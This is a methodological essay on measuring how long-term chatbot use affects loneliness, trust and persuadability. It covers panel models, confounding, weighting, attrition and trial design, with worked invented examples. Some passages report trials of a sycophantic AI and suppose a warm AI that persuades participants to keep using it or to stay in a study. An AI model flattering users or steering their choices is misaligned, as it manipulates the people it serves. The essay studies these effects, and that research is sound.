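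Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people completed at least one survey and 979 completed all four. In each survey, participants said how often over the previous four months they had turned to chatbots for social reasons, such as regular chats, company or advice about important choices. Between 26% and 30% had done so at each survey.

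Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about feeling emotionally isolated, people who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who increased this use tended to feel more isolated four months later. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and similar in size. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but heavier use did not significantly predict feeling less connected later.

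In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the difference by saying that social connection is part of people's more stable self-image, which chatbots are unlikely to change. This is plausible, but the panel could also have missed a small effect. Folk and Dunn urge caution about all of these results because their analyses were exploratory.

Whether loneliness leads people to use chatbots may matter more for cumulative influence than whether chatbots make people lonelier, which was the focus of most of the coverage. If isolation leads people to ask an AI about life decisions, its advice goes disproportionately to people who have few others who might question it.

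### Two directions, two equations

Heavy chatbot users may be lonelier because loneliness led them to chatbots in the first place, which is called reverse causation. With several waves, researchers can check which change tends to come first. They often use a cross-lagged panel model like the one in the Dutch recipe study, with one equation for each direction:

isolation now = c1 + β1 × isolation at last wave + γ1 × use at last wave + error

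use now = c2 + β2 × use at last wave + γ2 × isolation at last wave + error

The constants c1 and c2 set the overall levels, and β1 and β2 describe how far isolation and use carry over from one wave to the next. γ1 and γ2 matter most here. Among people who were equally isolated at the last wave, γ1 is the expected difference in isolation now for each extra unit of earlier use. Likewise, γ2 describes how earlier isolation predicts later use.

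If γ1 and γ2 are both positive, isolation and chatbot use reinforce each other. The equations have the same form as the earlier model of trust feedback, so the loop grows without limit only if γ1 × γ2 exceeds (1 − β1)(1 − β2). Suppose both β's are 0.3 and both γ's are 0.05, measured in standard deviations. The product of the γ's is then 0.0025, far below the threshold of 0.49. Someone whose use jumped by one standard deviation would be 0.05 standard deviations more isolated at the next wave, and that extra isolation would raise her use by only 0.0025 standard deviations at the wave after.

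These coefficients are invented, but Folk described the real effects as small. He also cautioned 404 Media against the word "spiral", because something else in people's lives could be raising both isolation and chatbot use. Hedrih adds that average social use of chatbots did not change significantly over the year, which counts against a spiral in large numbers of people.

### Why stable differences can change the answer

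Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, showed that the model can produce false effects when people differ from one another in lasting ways. Suppose half of the variation in both isolation and chatbot use comes from stable differences between people, and the rest is random fluctuation. Suppose also that the stable parts correlate at 0.6, perhaps because shy people tend to be high on both. A change in someone's chatbot use would then have no effect on their isolation, but the model would still estimate both cross-lagged effects, γ1 and γ2, at about 0.16.

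A person's chatbot use can help predict her next isolation score even if it doesn't affect that score. A single score is an imperfect measure of how isolated she usually is, and her chatbot use provides more information about that.

The random-intercept version of the model deals with this by splitting each score into three parts:

isolation at a wave = everyone's average at that wave + the person's usual difference from average + her deviation at that wave

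Researchers split use in the same way and then apply the two cross-lagged equations only to the deviations. This lets them test whether a person who uses chatbots more than she usually does later becomes more isolated than she usually is. The recipe study used this version.

The two versions of the model can give very different results. Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, applied both to six waves of data on how much smoking 4,671 adolescents in Minnesota saw in films and how much they smoked. The cross-lagged coefficients differed in size, sign and statistical significance. The random-intercept version needs at least three waves, which Folk and Dunn's panel has, but 39% of the 270 studies in a review cited by Usami had only two.

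Removing stable differences between people also leaves less variation to study, especially when an outcome hardly changes. Usami estimated that stable differences made up about 25% of the variation in depressive symptoms among Tokyo adolescents, but about 75% of the variation in body mass index. If social connection is more like body mass index, four waves may contain too little change within each person to reveal a small effect of chatbots.

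The other drawback is a bigger problem for studies of cumulative influence. Someone who joins a panel after two years of nightly conversations with a companion may already be more isolated because of them. If that effect is permanent, the random-intercept model treats it as part of her usual level and removes it. Hamaker (2023) reports in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward* that defenders of the original model argue that many psychological theories concern longer-lasting differences. Cumulative influence is a good example, but returning to the original model doesn't solve the problem, because it mixes any lasting effect of AI with all the other reasons that people differ. Researchers would do better to recruit people before they start using AI, though this is becoming difficult.

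### Confounders that change over time

The random-intercept model removes only differences between people that stay constant over time. If Nadia loses her job in March, she may spend the summer alone at home, feeling more isolated than usual and talking to a chatbot more, even if neither change caused the other.

Sorjonen, Nilsonne and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious effects in random-intercept cross-lagged panel models*, used simulations to show that a lasting but temporary condition of this kind can produce false cross-lagged effects. They also reanalysed data on self-esteem and problematic eating from 1,856 Dutch teenagers, and different analyses suggested that one increased the other, decreased it or had no effect.

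Folk and Dunn reduced this risk by asking about major life events, including moving home, breaking up and becoming a parent. These events did not predict greater chatbot use four months later, so they are unlikely to explain much of the result. But gradual changes, such as a friendship fading or a job taking up more evenings, might not appear in a list of events.

### How adjusting for loneliness can hide an effect

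If loneliness is a confounder, researchers can measure it and compare people who are equally lonely. This works if loneliness affects chatbot use but isn't affected by it. It can fail if earlier use has also changed how lonely people are, which the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) calls treatment-confounder feedback.

An invented example shows why. Suppose we want to know how two months with a companion app affect people's trust in AI advice, on a 100-point scale. In January, a lottery gives the app to 400 of 800 people. By the end of the month, 60% of the users are lonely, compared with 20% of the others. In February everyone can choose, and 75% of lonely people use the app, compared with 25% of those who aren't lonely. Trust starts at 40. Each month of use directly adds 5 points, and being lonely at the end of January adds 10. (These effects are much larger than those in real trials,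 to make the arithmetic easy to follow.)

If everyone used the app in both months, 60% would be lonely and average trust would be 56. If nobody used it, 20% would be lonely and average trust would be 42. The true effect on trust is therefore 14 points, with 10 direct and 4 through loneliness.

The researchers can't observe everyone under both histories. They see these people, along with 320 others who used the app in only one month:

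| App use | Lonely after January | Not lonely after January |
|---|---|---|
| Both months | 180 people, trust 60 | 40 people, trust 50 |
| Neither month | 20 people, trust 50 | 240 people, trust 40 |

The two rows average 58.2 and 40.8, a difference of 17.4 points. This is too large, because lonely people were more likely to use the app in February and would have trusted AI more anyway. If we compare the rows separately for lonely people and for everyone else, the difference is 10 points in each column. This is too small, because it leaves out the 4 points of trust that the app added by making people lonely.

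Adjusting for loneliness can cause a further error. Suppose a breakup made some people both lonely and more open to advice from anyone. Lonely people who didn't use the app would probably include many who had a breakup, while some lonely users would be lonely only because of the app. Comparing the two groups would therefore understate how much the app increases trust. UC Davis' *Treatment-Confounder Feedback* warns that ordinary regression can even give an effect with the wrong sign.

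### Weighting people by how likely their choice was

A different method leaves January's effect on loneliness intact and corrects only for the way loneliness influenced February's choice. Each person gets a weight equal to 1 divided by the probability that someone with their loneliness would make the choice they made:

- A lonely person who used the app in February had a 75% chance of doing so and gets a weight of 1.33. The 180 lonely people who used it in both months therefore count as 240.
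- A person who wasn't lonely had a 25% chance of using it and gets a weight of 4 if they did. The 40 such people who used it in both months count as 160.
- Among those who used it in neither month, the 20 lonely people get a weight of 4 and count as 80. The 240 others get a weight of 1.33 and count as 320.

After weighting, 60% of the people who used the app in both months are lonely, the same share as among all January users. Their average trust is 56. Among those who never used it, 20% are lonely and average trust is 42. The 14-point difference in trust equals the true effect.

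Researchers then fit a simple equation to the weighted data, called a marginal structural model:

average trust = α0 + α1 × January use + α2 × February use

Here α0 is 42, α1 is 9 and α2 is 5. January's coefficient is larger because it includes the 4 points that came through loneliness.

The lottery made January easy, since everyone had the same chance of getting the app. In a real panel, people choose every time, and researchers multiply a weight for each period. *Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* (2026) gives the usual formula for two periods:

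weight = P(a1) / P(a1 given L0) × P(a2 given a1) / P(a2 given a1, L0, L1)

P means probability, a1 and a2 are the person's choices in the two periods, and L0 and L1 are the confounders before each choice. The probabilities on top keep the weights from becoming unnecessarily large. In the example, they change the weights but not the answer.

### What the weights can't fix

The method recovered the right answer because loneliness was the only thing that influenced both February's choice and later trust. In practice, researchers must measure every such influence before each choice. Keogh, Daniel and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of Longitudinal Studies With Repeated Outcome Measures*, note that these influences can include earlier values of the outcome. People who already trust an AI are likely to use it more, so a study of influence would have to measure trust at every wave, along with loneliness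 and anything else that might lead people both to use the app and to believe it.

Some people of every kind must also have made each choice, a condition called positivity. If 98% of lonely users kept using the app, each of the few who stopped would get a weight of 50. The estimate for stopping would then depend heavily on a handful of unusual people, and there may be nobody to compare with the most attached users of a companion.

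"Use" must also mean roughly the same thing for everyone. A month of asking a chatbot for recipes and a month of telling it about a divorce are different treatments, even if the number of messages is the same. Researchers have to estimate the probabilities used in the weights from data, so a poor model of why people use chatbots gives poor weights.

*Adjusting for Unmeasured Confounding in Marginal Structural Models with Propensity-Score Fixed Effects* (Blackwell and Yamauchi, 2021) combines weighting with an adjustment for stable, unmeasured differences between people, such as a lifelong suspicion of experts. The proof that the method works relies on the number of time periods growing along with the number of people, so the method is better suited to daily or weekly records than to a panel with four waves.

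Health researchers already compare whole histories. *Loneliness patterns across time and subsequent risk of psychotic experiences* compares adolescents' expected mental health at 16 if they had been lonely at 12, at 14, at both ages or at neither. It uses a related method that simulates each history instead of weighting people. A panel on chatbots could compare beliefs after steady use, early use only, late use only and no use. This comparison would be much closer to the definition of cumulative influence than a single cross-lagged coefficient is.

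### What people do and who chooses to do it

Usage records are an alternative to asking people how often they talk to an AI. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues in ChatGPT conversations, such as a user seeking support. Most of these cues appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. One possible explanation is that talking aloud makes people more emotional with an AI.

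But the trial by Fang and colleagues assigned people to voice or text, and Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence in that trial that voice led to more emotional conversations. They suggest that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. If so, the usage records accurately showed what people did, but the difference between voice and text came largely from who chose each one.

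Phang and colleagues also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode for up to three months. For each person, they fitted a line to the daily share of conversations that contained each type of emotional cue. Most people changed little. A small number showed more cues over time and others showed fewer. The researchers could not tell whether the AI or events in people's lives had caused the increases, because they knew too little about the users.

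The decreases are open to some doubt too, because they may reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. People entered the group on a day when they were among the top 1,000 users by number of voice messages. That unusually busy day may also have been an unusually emotional one, in which case later days would look calmer even if the person's relationship with ChatGPT had not changed.

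In the month-long trial, participants who socialised less at the start tended to use ChatGPT for longer, and those who used it for longer tended to socialise less by the end. Yet the participants who socialised least at the start tended to gain some contact. All three correlations can hold at once because they were weak (0.09, 0.22 and 0.07, ignoring their signs). Phang and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean may explain the gain. Someone who fills in the first survey after an unusually quiet period will probably report more contact a month later, regardless of how they use a chatbot.

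### Asking an AI to decide

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) has the longest individual records. It analyses 140,834 messages that 52 people in the US sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. An AI model sorted the messages about personal, subjective matters into two kinds. In "oracle" messages, the user asks the AI to interpret a situation, make a judgement, decide or write something for them, such as whether a manager was unfair. In the others, the user asks for help with their own thinking, such as what might make criticism fair.

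The share of oracle messages rose steadily over the period. The correlation between time and the share in each three-month block was 0.80, which describes how steady the rise was, not how large. Requests to make decisions and to interpret people or situations became relatively more common, while requests to lay out options became less common.

This does not prove that long use makes people defer to AI. Cheng and colleagues recruited people who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters at the time of the study. Someone who asked for a lot of personal advice in 2023 and then stopped would not have qualified, so the sample leans towards people whose personal use had grown. The AI models also improved greatly during those years, and asking them personal questions became more normal. To separate these changes from the effect of a person's own history, researchers would need to compare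 long-standing and newer users on the same date, and 52 people are too few for that.

A public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, which did not select people for their later personal use, showed a partly similar trend. Requests for interpretation and judgement rose as a share of personal questions. As a share of all messages, only the rise in requests for interpretation was statistically significant.

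The donated messages are more convincing as a check on self-reports. Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their most frequent way of using AI for personal questions. As a group, they ranked asking the AI to decide fourth, but it came first in their messages. They ranked exploring different perspectives second, but it came second to last. Panels that ask people to recall four months of use, as Folk and Dunn's did, may therefore contain large errors. If isolated people remember their use differently from others, those errors could distort the measured link between AI use and loneliness.

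Message counts also have a weakness, since a request for an evening plan counts as much as a question about ending a marriage. Participants describing their use may have been thinking of the conversations that mattered to them. One participant reported letting AI decide things when under stress or facing big decisions, and working things out themselves when life returned to normal. Such stress is a confounder that changes over time, because it could lead a person both to consult an AI and to change their mind about a job or a partner.

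Neither survey panels nor usage records show what a person would have believed or done without the AI. If a chatbot tells a woman every week to leave her job and she resigns in June, she might have resigned then anyway. She might also have resigned in April if she hadn't had the chatbot to complain to.

Usage records can support firmer conclusions when researchers randomly assign people to different AIs. Cheng and colleagues applied their method to 95,405 messages from the three-week flattery trial. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic AI and 5.5% of messages to the challenging one, compared with 4.4% for the neutral AI. Their share rose significantly over the three weeks with the sycophantic AI but not with the neutral one, although this does not establish that the two trends differed. The AI's behaviour apparently changed how often people asked it for a verdict, but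 the messages do not show how often they accepted it.

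## Attrition and other ways multi-week studies go wrong

When people choose which AI they talk to, confounding makes its effects on them hard to study. Random assignment removes that confounding, at least at the start. Over the following weeks, people leave the study, skip sessions, use other chatbots and get used to the questionnaires, so a trial that began with balanced groups can still produce a misleading result.

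### People who never start and people who leave

Attrition figures often combine people who never started with people who left partway through. People who sign up but never talk to the AI can't have left because of it. If they also don't know which group they are in, losing them limits whom the results apply to but doesn't bias the comparison between groups. People who leave after several conversations are a bigger concern, since the AI may be why they left.

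*The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a single-session study of persuasion by voice, reports separately how many people never started and how many left partway through. Of the 1,082 people who accepted the study, 192 never opened it. Of the 870 who passed an early attention check, 186 (21%) left before the end, apparently mostly because of technical problems. Several trials that lasted weeks lost a smaller share of their participants.

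| Study | Invited or signed up | Started | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Talk2AI*, four weekly conversations | 2,545 invited | Not given | 814 (770 analysed) |
| *Tailored to you*, five days | 1,381 completed the intake survey | 1,107 completed the first session | 999, or 90% of those who started (992 analysed) |
| Kirk and colleagues, four weeks | 2,028 | 1,996 | 1,820, or 91% of those who started |
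| Kirk and colleagues, one session and a later survey | 1,506 | 1,506 | 86.5% |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, three weeks | 1,400 | 1,364 analysed | 84.3% of the AI groups (all 12 sessions), 90% of the no-AI group (both surveys) |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, follow-up after a median of 10 months | – | 4,055 | 2,782 (69%) |
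| *The AI's Poker Face*, one session | 1,082 | 870 | 684, or 79% (616 analysed) |
| Zhu and colleagues, two sessions two weeks apart | – | 527 | 350 (66%) |
| Zhao and colleagues, two weeks | 625 | – | 86% of the 14-day group, 74% of the one-day group |
| Folk and Dunn, four surveys over a year | – | 2,149 answered at least one | 979 answered all four (46%) |

The percentages are only roughly comparable because the studies define "finished" differently. Akbulut and colleagues removed anyone who missed a day's deadline, whereas Kirk and colleagues let people miss one session a week. Only 78.6% of participants in the four-week trial attended every session, so its completion rate would have been much lower under the stricter rule. The 90% for the five-day trial also leaves out about 40 people who began the first session but did not complete it, and who may have been the people who liked the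 AI least. Including them lowers the figure to 87%.

*Talk2AI* lost many more people, but dividing its 814 finishers by the 2,545 people first invited does not give a true completion rate, because 2,644 people registered. The 4,447 completed conversations allow a better estimate. The finishers account for 3,256 of them, and the other 1,191 came from people who completed one to three each, so roughly 400 to 1,200 people talked to the AI at least once and then stopped. Between 41% and 67% of those who completed a first conversation therefore completed all four. The stable convictions that Carrillo and colleagues found are those of people who were willing to argue with an AI four times. The people who left could have been more stubborn or more easily swayed.

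Researchers also remove some participants from the data. The Talk2AI team excluded participants who gave the same answer to all 24 questions about their personality, thinking style and trust in AI. Some questions were worded in opposite directions, so identical answers suggest that a person wasn't reading. But participants answered these questions every week, and boredom in week four could result from the earlier conversations. Excluding bored participants can bias a study in the same way as participants dropping out.

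### Equal drop-out rates can hide different losses

Who leaves a study matters as well as how many. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026), an interview study about AI in museums, began with 23 people in 2023 and had 19 left in 2026. Those who withdrew included the only two collection researchers, one of whom had been strongly resistant to AI. Resistance seemed to soften in the later interviews, perhaps partly because these two had left.

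In a trial, the same problem can arise even if every group loses the same number of people. Suppose 100 people use a warm AI and 100 use a cold one, and half of each group is lonely. After a month, lonely people rate their attachment to the AI at 60 out of 100 and everyone else rates it at 40, whichever version they used, so warmth has no effect on attachment. But ten people who aren't lonely leave the warm group because they find the AI pushy, and ten lonely people leave the cold group because it doesn't comfort them. The average is now 51.1 in the warm group and 48.9 in the cold group, so the trial would show a difference of 2.2 points that warmth didn't cause.

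Kirk and colleagues also kept about 90% of the people in each group, and found no difference in attrition between groups. Losses like those in the example would explain about a third of the 6-point gap in separation distress between their warm and cold groups. Low attrition also limits how much dropout could distort other results. Ratings of how engaging the cold AI was rose by about 3.6 points over the month. For dropout to explain the whole rise, the roughly 9% who left would have had to rate the AI some 40 points lower than everyone else.

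Researchers usually test whether drop-out rates differ significantly between groups, but these tests can miss differences that matter. In *The AI's Poker Face*, the p-value was 0.064, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the researchers concluded there was no evidence of differential attrition. That result is a weak basis for assuming that the rates were equal. The p-value in *Tailored to you* was higher, at 0.22, but with about 370 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only gaps of around six percentage points or more, such as 7% against 13%.

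Ibrahim and colleagues report no significant difference in attrition across conditions in their three-week flattery trial. Their statistics (χ² = 2.05, p = 0.36) fit a comparison of three groups, so the test probably left out the group without AI. If all four groups were about the same size, the gap between 15.7% attrition in the AI groups and 10% in the no-AI group would be significant (p ≈ 0.01). But the two rates measure different things, since the AI groups had to complete 12 conversations and the no-AI group only two surveys.

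The AI may also affect whether participants leave, and that effect deserves study in its own right. In two of the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people were less likely to leave when they talked to an AI than when they talked to a human persuader. The link is more direct in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, where participants discussed with the AI every week whether they would continue in the study. If a warm AI persuades people to stay, some of those who remain in its group are people it has already influenced.

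### What researchers can do about missing answers

Analysts usually start by comparing people in the groups they were randomly assigned to (intention to treat), as the French researchers planned to do. This keeps the random groups intact, but the answers of people who stopped responding are still missing.

Ibrahim and colleagues combined this approach with a method that assumes answers are "missing at random". This means that, among people with the same recorded information, those who leave would have answered like those who stay. It doesn't mean that people leave by chance. Suppose Nadia rates an AI's advice 5 out of 7 in the first week and 4 in the second, then leaves. The method relies on people with similar ratings who stayed. If she left because the AI took her sister's side in an argument on the first day of week three, her missing rating would probably have been lower than theirs.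 Akbulut and colleagues analysed only people who had completed all five sessions, which requires a stronger assumption because it makes less use of what leavers said before they left.

Researchers can also weight people by their chance of answering the last survey. These weights can correct for the loss of lonely people, for example, but only if the lonely people who left resembled those who stayed. Kirk and colleagues repeated their main analyses with weights based on a similar principle, and their results held.

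Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee, show how far a result could move under the most extreme pattern of loss. Suppose 84% of an AI group and 90% of a no-AI group answer the final survey, and the AI group scores 0.20 standard deviations higher. The bounds rest on an assumption that being given the AI made some people leave but didn't make anyone stay. The no-AI respondents then include some people who would have left if they had been given the AI. Their share is:

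(90 − 84) / 90 = 6.7%

Researchers can't tell who these people are. They therefore remove the highest-scoring 6.7% of the no-AI respondents and recalculate the effect, then put them back and do the same with the lowest-scoring 6.7%. If scores follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), removing a share p from one end moves the average by:

shift = φ(z) / (1 − p)

Here z is the cut-off point in standard deviations and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at that point. With p at 0.067, z is 1.50 and φ(z) is 0.129, so the average moves by about 0.14 standard deviations. Removing the top scorers lowers the no-AI average and raises the estimated effect to 0.34, while removing the bottom scorers reduces it to 0.06. The true effect on people who would have answered whichever group they were in lies between these values, before allowing for sampling error.

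The retention rates in this example come from the flattery trial, but the calculation only illustrates a comparison of AI with no AI. It does not reanalyze the trial's main results, which compare a sycophantic AI with a neutral one.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much attrition could matter in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, where 86% of one group and 74% of the other finished. Trimming 14% of the group with more finishers moves its average by up to 0.26 standard deviations, so the reported benefit of 0.10 for loneliness could be anything from a harm of 0.16 to a benefit of 0.36. Using loneliness scores from before the trial could narrow this range. If these scores explain three-quarters of the variation in the final scores, trimming among people who began equally lonely could halve the shift, though the range would still just include zero.

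*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* applies Lee bounds to its data. Between 3.5% and 5% of people left each experiment after being matched with a partner, and in two experiments the rate differed between groups. Because so few people were missing, the bounds required little trimming, and the AI's advantage over humans remained positive at both ends.

The AI's lead in the follow-up months later also remained under Lee bounds. This is somewhat less reassuring, because the bounds depend on the difference in return rates, which was small, and not on the total loss, which was large. If both groups keep 90% of their members, as in the example with the warm and cold AIs, the method trims nobody and leaves the false 2.2-point effect unchanged. It can't detect an AI that drives some people away while keeping others who would have left.

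### Answers that change because researchers keep asking

People who answer the same questions every week may start to think about them between surveys. The museum study's researchers suspected that annual interviews had prompted participants to notice AI more and to rehearse a neat story of how they had changed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* did not ask participants whether they thought their partner was human, partly because the question could have affected later conversations.

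Repeated testing can also tire people. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) asked 67 people to judge whether news items were real in sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, participants discussed some items with a chatbot that tried to lead them to the right answer, then judged new items without help. Their accuracy on the new items was 15.3% lower in week 4 than in week 0, and the researchers concluded that AI help may weaken people's own ability to spot misinformation.

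Fatigue is a plausible alternative to skill loss as an explanation. The last test followed discussions of up to nine rounds per item, and it grew from four items in the first session to six in the later ones, although Rani and colleagues left the two extra items out of this analysis. Accuracy in unassisted judgements before the discussions did not change significantly, but it should have fallen too if people had lost a skill over the month. A group that took the same tests without talking to the AI would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations.

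Repeated questions distort a comparison between randomised groups less if everyone answers the same ones. In the flattery trial, the three AI groups did, but the no-AI group answered only the first and last surveys. Any comparison with that group therefore includes the effects of three weeks of questionnaires, which could raise or lower a result. For example, questions about friends might remind someone to call one, or make her notice how rarely she does.

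### Guessing what the study is about

Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues answered questions about their bond with the AI every Friday, so many could probably guess that the researchers were interested in attachment. People who guess a study's aim often give the answers they think researchers want, which usually pushes results towards the expected effect. But people who resent the idea that a chatbot could win them over may understate their bond.

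Random assignment removes much of this bias when people don't know what the other groups are doing, because everyone sees the same questions. Some bias may remain, because an AI that jokes and claims to have feelings gives a stronger hint about the study's purpose than a formal one does, and people who use it may be more likely to guess that purpose.

Outcomes with a cost give people a reason to set the researchers' wishes aside. In the paperclip task in *Tailored to you*, for example, participants believed that accepting an AI's absurd suggestions could cost them money. (Everyone received the full bonus in the end.)

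### Other AI systems and ignored instructions

People assigned to a no-AI group can still use AI at home, which tends to make AI look less influential than it is. If a quarter of them have conversations like those in the study, with the same effect, a true difference of 0.20 standard deviations will appear as 0.15.

Participants' use of AI outside the study can weaken comparisons between two versions of an AI. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a third of participants had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so daily. Ten minutes with a slightly colder chatbot may change little for someone who already confides in ChatGPT every night.

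Akbulut and colleagues found that their results held after adjusting for participants' use of other AI. This check works well if outside use is simply a habit people already had. But if some participants returned to their usual chatbot because the study's AI kept no memory from one day to the next, their outside use was partly a result of the group they were in. Adjusting for it could then hide part of the effect, as adjusting for loneliness can in a panel study.

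Participants also don't always do the task as instructed. About 15% of the conversations recorded in *Talk2AI* were incomplete, some because of connection problems. Carrillo and colleagues also flagged participants who sent the same text three or more times, since they may not have intended to do the task. Skipped or careless conversations usually shrink the difference between groups when researchers analyse everyone in the group they were assigned to. Excluding careless participants could bias the result in either direction, because an AI that bores people makes more of them careless.

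### When the AI or the questions change

A company can update its model halfway through a study. In the French trial, participants used an AI tool of their choice, so the researchers could not control updates. If an update affects every group equally, the comparison between groups remains fair, but the trend over time becomes hard to interpret. Rising attachment in week three might come from growing familiarity or from a friendlier model. Without knowing what changed, we can't say whether an update would raise or lower the result.

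Researchers can keep the AI from changing mid-study by using one version of the model throughout. Ibrahim and colleagues used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o in experiments that ran from January to April 2026, so the AI didn't change during their trial, but it was over a year old at the start. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that their model sometimes made conversations more emotional than they needed to be, so they changed its instructions for all groups before the main trial. If they had made the same change on day three of the trial, it could have looked like an effect of getting to know the AI.

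A question's meaning can also change during a study, even if its wording doesn't. At the start of *Talk2AI*, 69 of the 770 participants had never heard of language models like ChatGPT. The trust questionnaire included a statement about feeling uncomfortable if conversations with a language model were suddenly cut off. These participants could only guess at an answer in week one, but by week four they could answer from experience. A rise in their scores could reflect growing attachment or a better understanding of the question.

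Talk2AI tested whether people's typical answers to individual questions shifted between weeks even when their underlying trust stayed the same. It compared a statistical model that allowed such shifts with one that did not. The stricter model fit only slightly worse, with a drop of 0.010 on a common index of fit against a tolerance of 0.011. The questionnaire therefore narrowly passed, but even the most flexible model tried did not fit especially well. The test also requires several questions about the same thing, so it couldn't cover conviction or opinion change, which were each measured with a single question.

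The direction of drift is often unknown. The question about separation distress in the trial by Kirk and colleagues is an exception. In the final week it referred to a permanent goodbye, which probably made attachment seem to grow more than it did.

### Many outcomes, many chances

Long studies collect a lot of data, and each extra outcome is another chance to find an effect that isn't there. A trial might measure 16 outcomes and compare two experimental groups with a control group on each outcome's average level and its trend over time. That makes 64 tests. Even if the AI had no effect, about three would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

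False findings can point in either direction, but their estimated effects are rarely small, because an estimate has to be fairly large to reach statistical significance. The results that researchers highlight therefore tend to exaggerate the true effects, especially in small studies.

Kirk and colleagues grouped related outcomes and used a correction that limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones. Akbulut and colleagues applied the same kind of correction only to the outcomes they had planned in advance. Uncorrected exploratory results are mainly useful for choosing what to test next.

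### Paying people to stay

Payment is the main reason these trials keep so many participants. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour plus bonuses for completed weeks, and Ibrahim and colleagues paid an extra $10 to people who completed all 12 conversations. Without these payments, missing answers would be a much bigger problem.

Paying participants keeps them using an AI they would otherwise have quit. Outside a paid study, many of the people who gradually came to like the cold AI in the trial by Kirk and colleagues might have deleted it after the first evening, before they had time to like it. The trial shows what happens when people use a cold AI for a month, but not how many would choose to use it for that long.

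Payment keeps people in a study who would rather have stopped, so it probably makes the average smaller than it would be among voluntary users for attachment and other effects that depend on liking the AI. If flattery influences people mainly by bringing them back more often, a trial that pays everyone for the same 12 conversations will also miss most of that influence. Payment probably makes the average larger for irritation or distrust, because people at home can stop using an AI that annoys them.

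## Study designs that could measure influence built on a relationship

The trials of warmth and memory mostly measured how people felt about an AI, and the studies that repeated a persuasion attempt had no newcomers for comparison. To find out whether weeks of contact make someone easier to persuade, researchers need to randomise twice, first to decide who builds a history with the AI and then to decide who gets a persuasion attempt. The four-group trial in Nadia's example does this. With a fifth group, researchers could test whether any change applies to AI in general or only to the AI a person knows.

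### A two-stage trial

Suppose researchers randomly assign people to eight weeks of everyday conversations with an AI, or to none. The AI never mentions the driving charge. In the last week, a second random draw decides who argues for the charge. Regular users hear the case from the AI they know, from an unfamiliar AI or from nobody. Newcomers hear it from an AI that is new to them or from nobody. When nobody argues for the charge, people discuss an unrelated subject instead. The average ratings might look like this (the numbers are invented):

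| Eight weeks of contact | Who argues for the charge | Average rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Familiar AI | 57 |
| Yes | Unfamiliar AI | 55 |
| Yes | Nobody | 44 |
| No | Unfamiliar AI | 50 |
| No | Nobody | 40 |

The familiar AI moved regular users by 13 points, and the unfamiliar AI moved newcomers by 10. The change in susceptibility is the difference between these two differences:

(57 − 44) − (50 − 40) = 3 points

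Comparing 57 with 50 would overstate the effect at 7 points, because regular users rated the charge 4 points higher even when nobody argued for it. For example, eight weeks of pleasant conversation might have made them rate everything a little more generously.

The unfamiliar AI moved regular users by 11 points, so 1 of the 3 extra points comes from greater openness to AI in general and the other 2 come from the history with one particular AI. If a real trial found that most of the extra influence came from this general openness, a bond with one companion app would also make people easier for other companies' chatbots to persuade.

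The unfamiliar AI should be the same model with a new name and no memory, since a different model might argue better. The familiar AI could still have an advantage because it remembers what kind of argument works on a person, even if the person doesn't trust it more. Researchers can rule this out by holding the arguments constant. Yazan and colleagues did this in their experiment on a flood-protection budget by giving the AI an answer template, with three bullet points explaining an argument and then a sentence encouraging participants to reconsider. The arguments were opinions about a fictional project, with no factual claims, so the AI's accuracy could not affect the results. This also makes the task fairly harmless, because participants don't form false beliefs about a real city.

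*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes a small-scale precedent. Some participants chatted casually with an AI agent for five turns before a second agent joined and began a persuasive dialogue. But the agent they had chatted with was being persuaded alongside them, so the experiment tests the influence of a new acquaintance's example more than trust in a familiar adviser.

### How many people the trial needs

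Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. For a plain comparison of two equal groups, each group needs about:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect a d of 0.1, each group needs about 1,570 people, or 3,140 in all.

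A difference between differences contains the random error of four averages instead of two, so the 2 at the start of the formula becomes a 4. Each of the four groups then needs about 3,140 people, and the trial needs roughly 12,500, plus the fifth group. Comparing a familiar AI with an unfamiliar one requires only a difference between two averages, because both groups have the same history. A team interested only in that question could recruit 3,140 people in total and give all of them eight weeks of contact.

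An effect as small as a d of 0.1 could still be a substantial change in susceptibility. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and a stranger's chatbot moves people by 10, an extra 0.1 adds 2.5 points, so the same arguments have a quarter more influence. In the earlier example, Nadia's susceptibility rose from 10 points to 15, which is a d of 0.2. A trial with a total of about 3,140 people across four groups could detect a change of that size.

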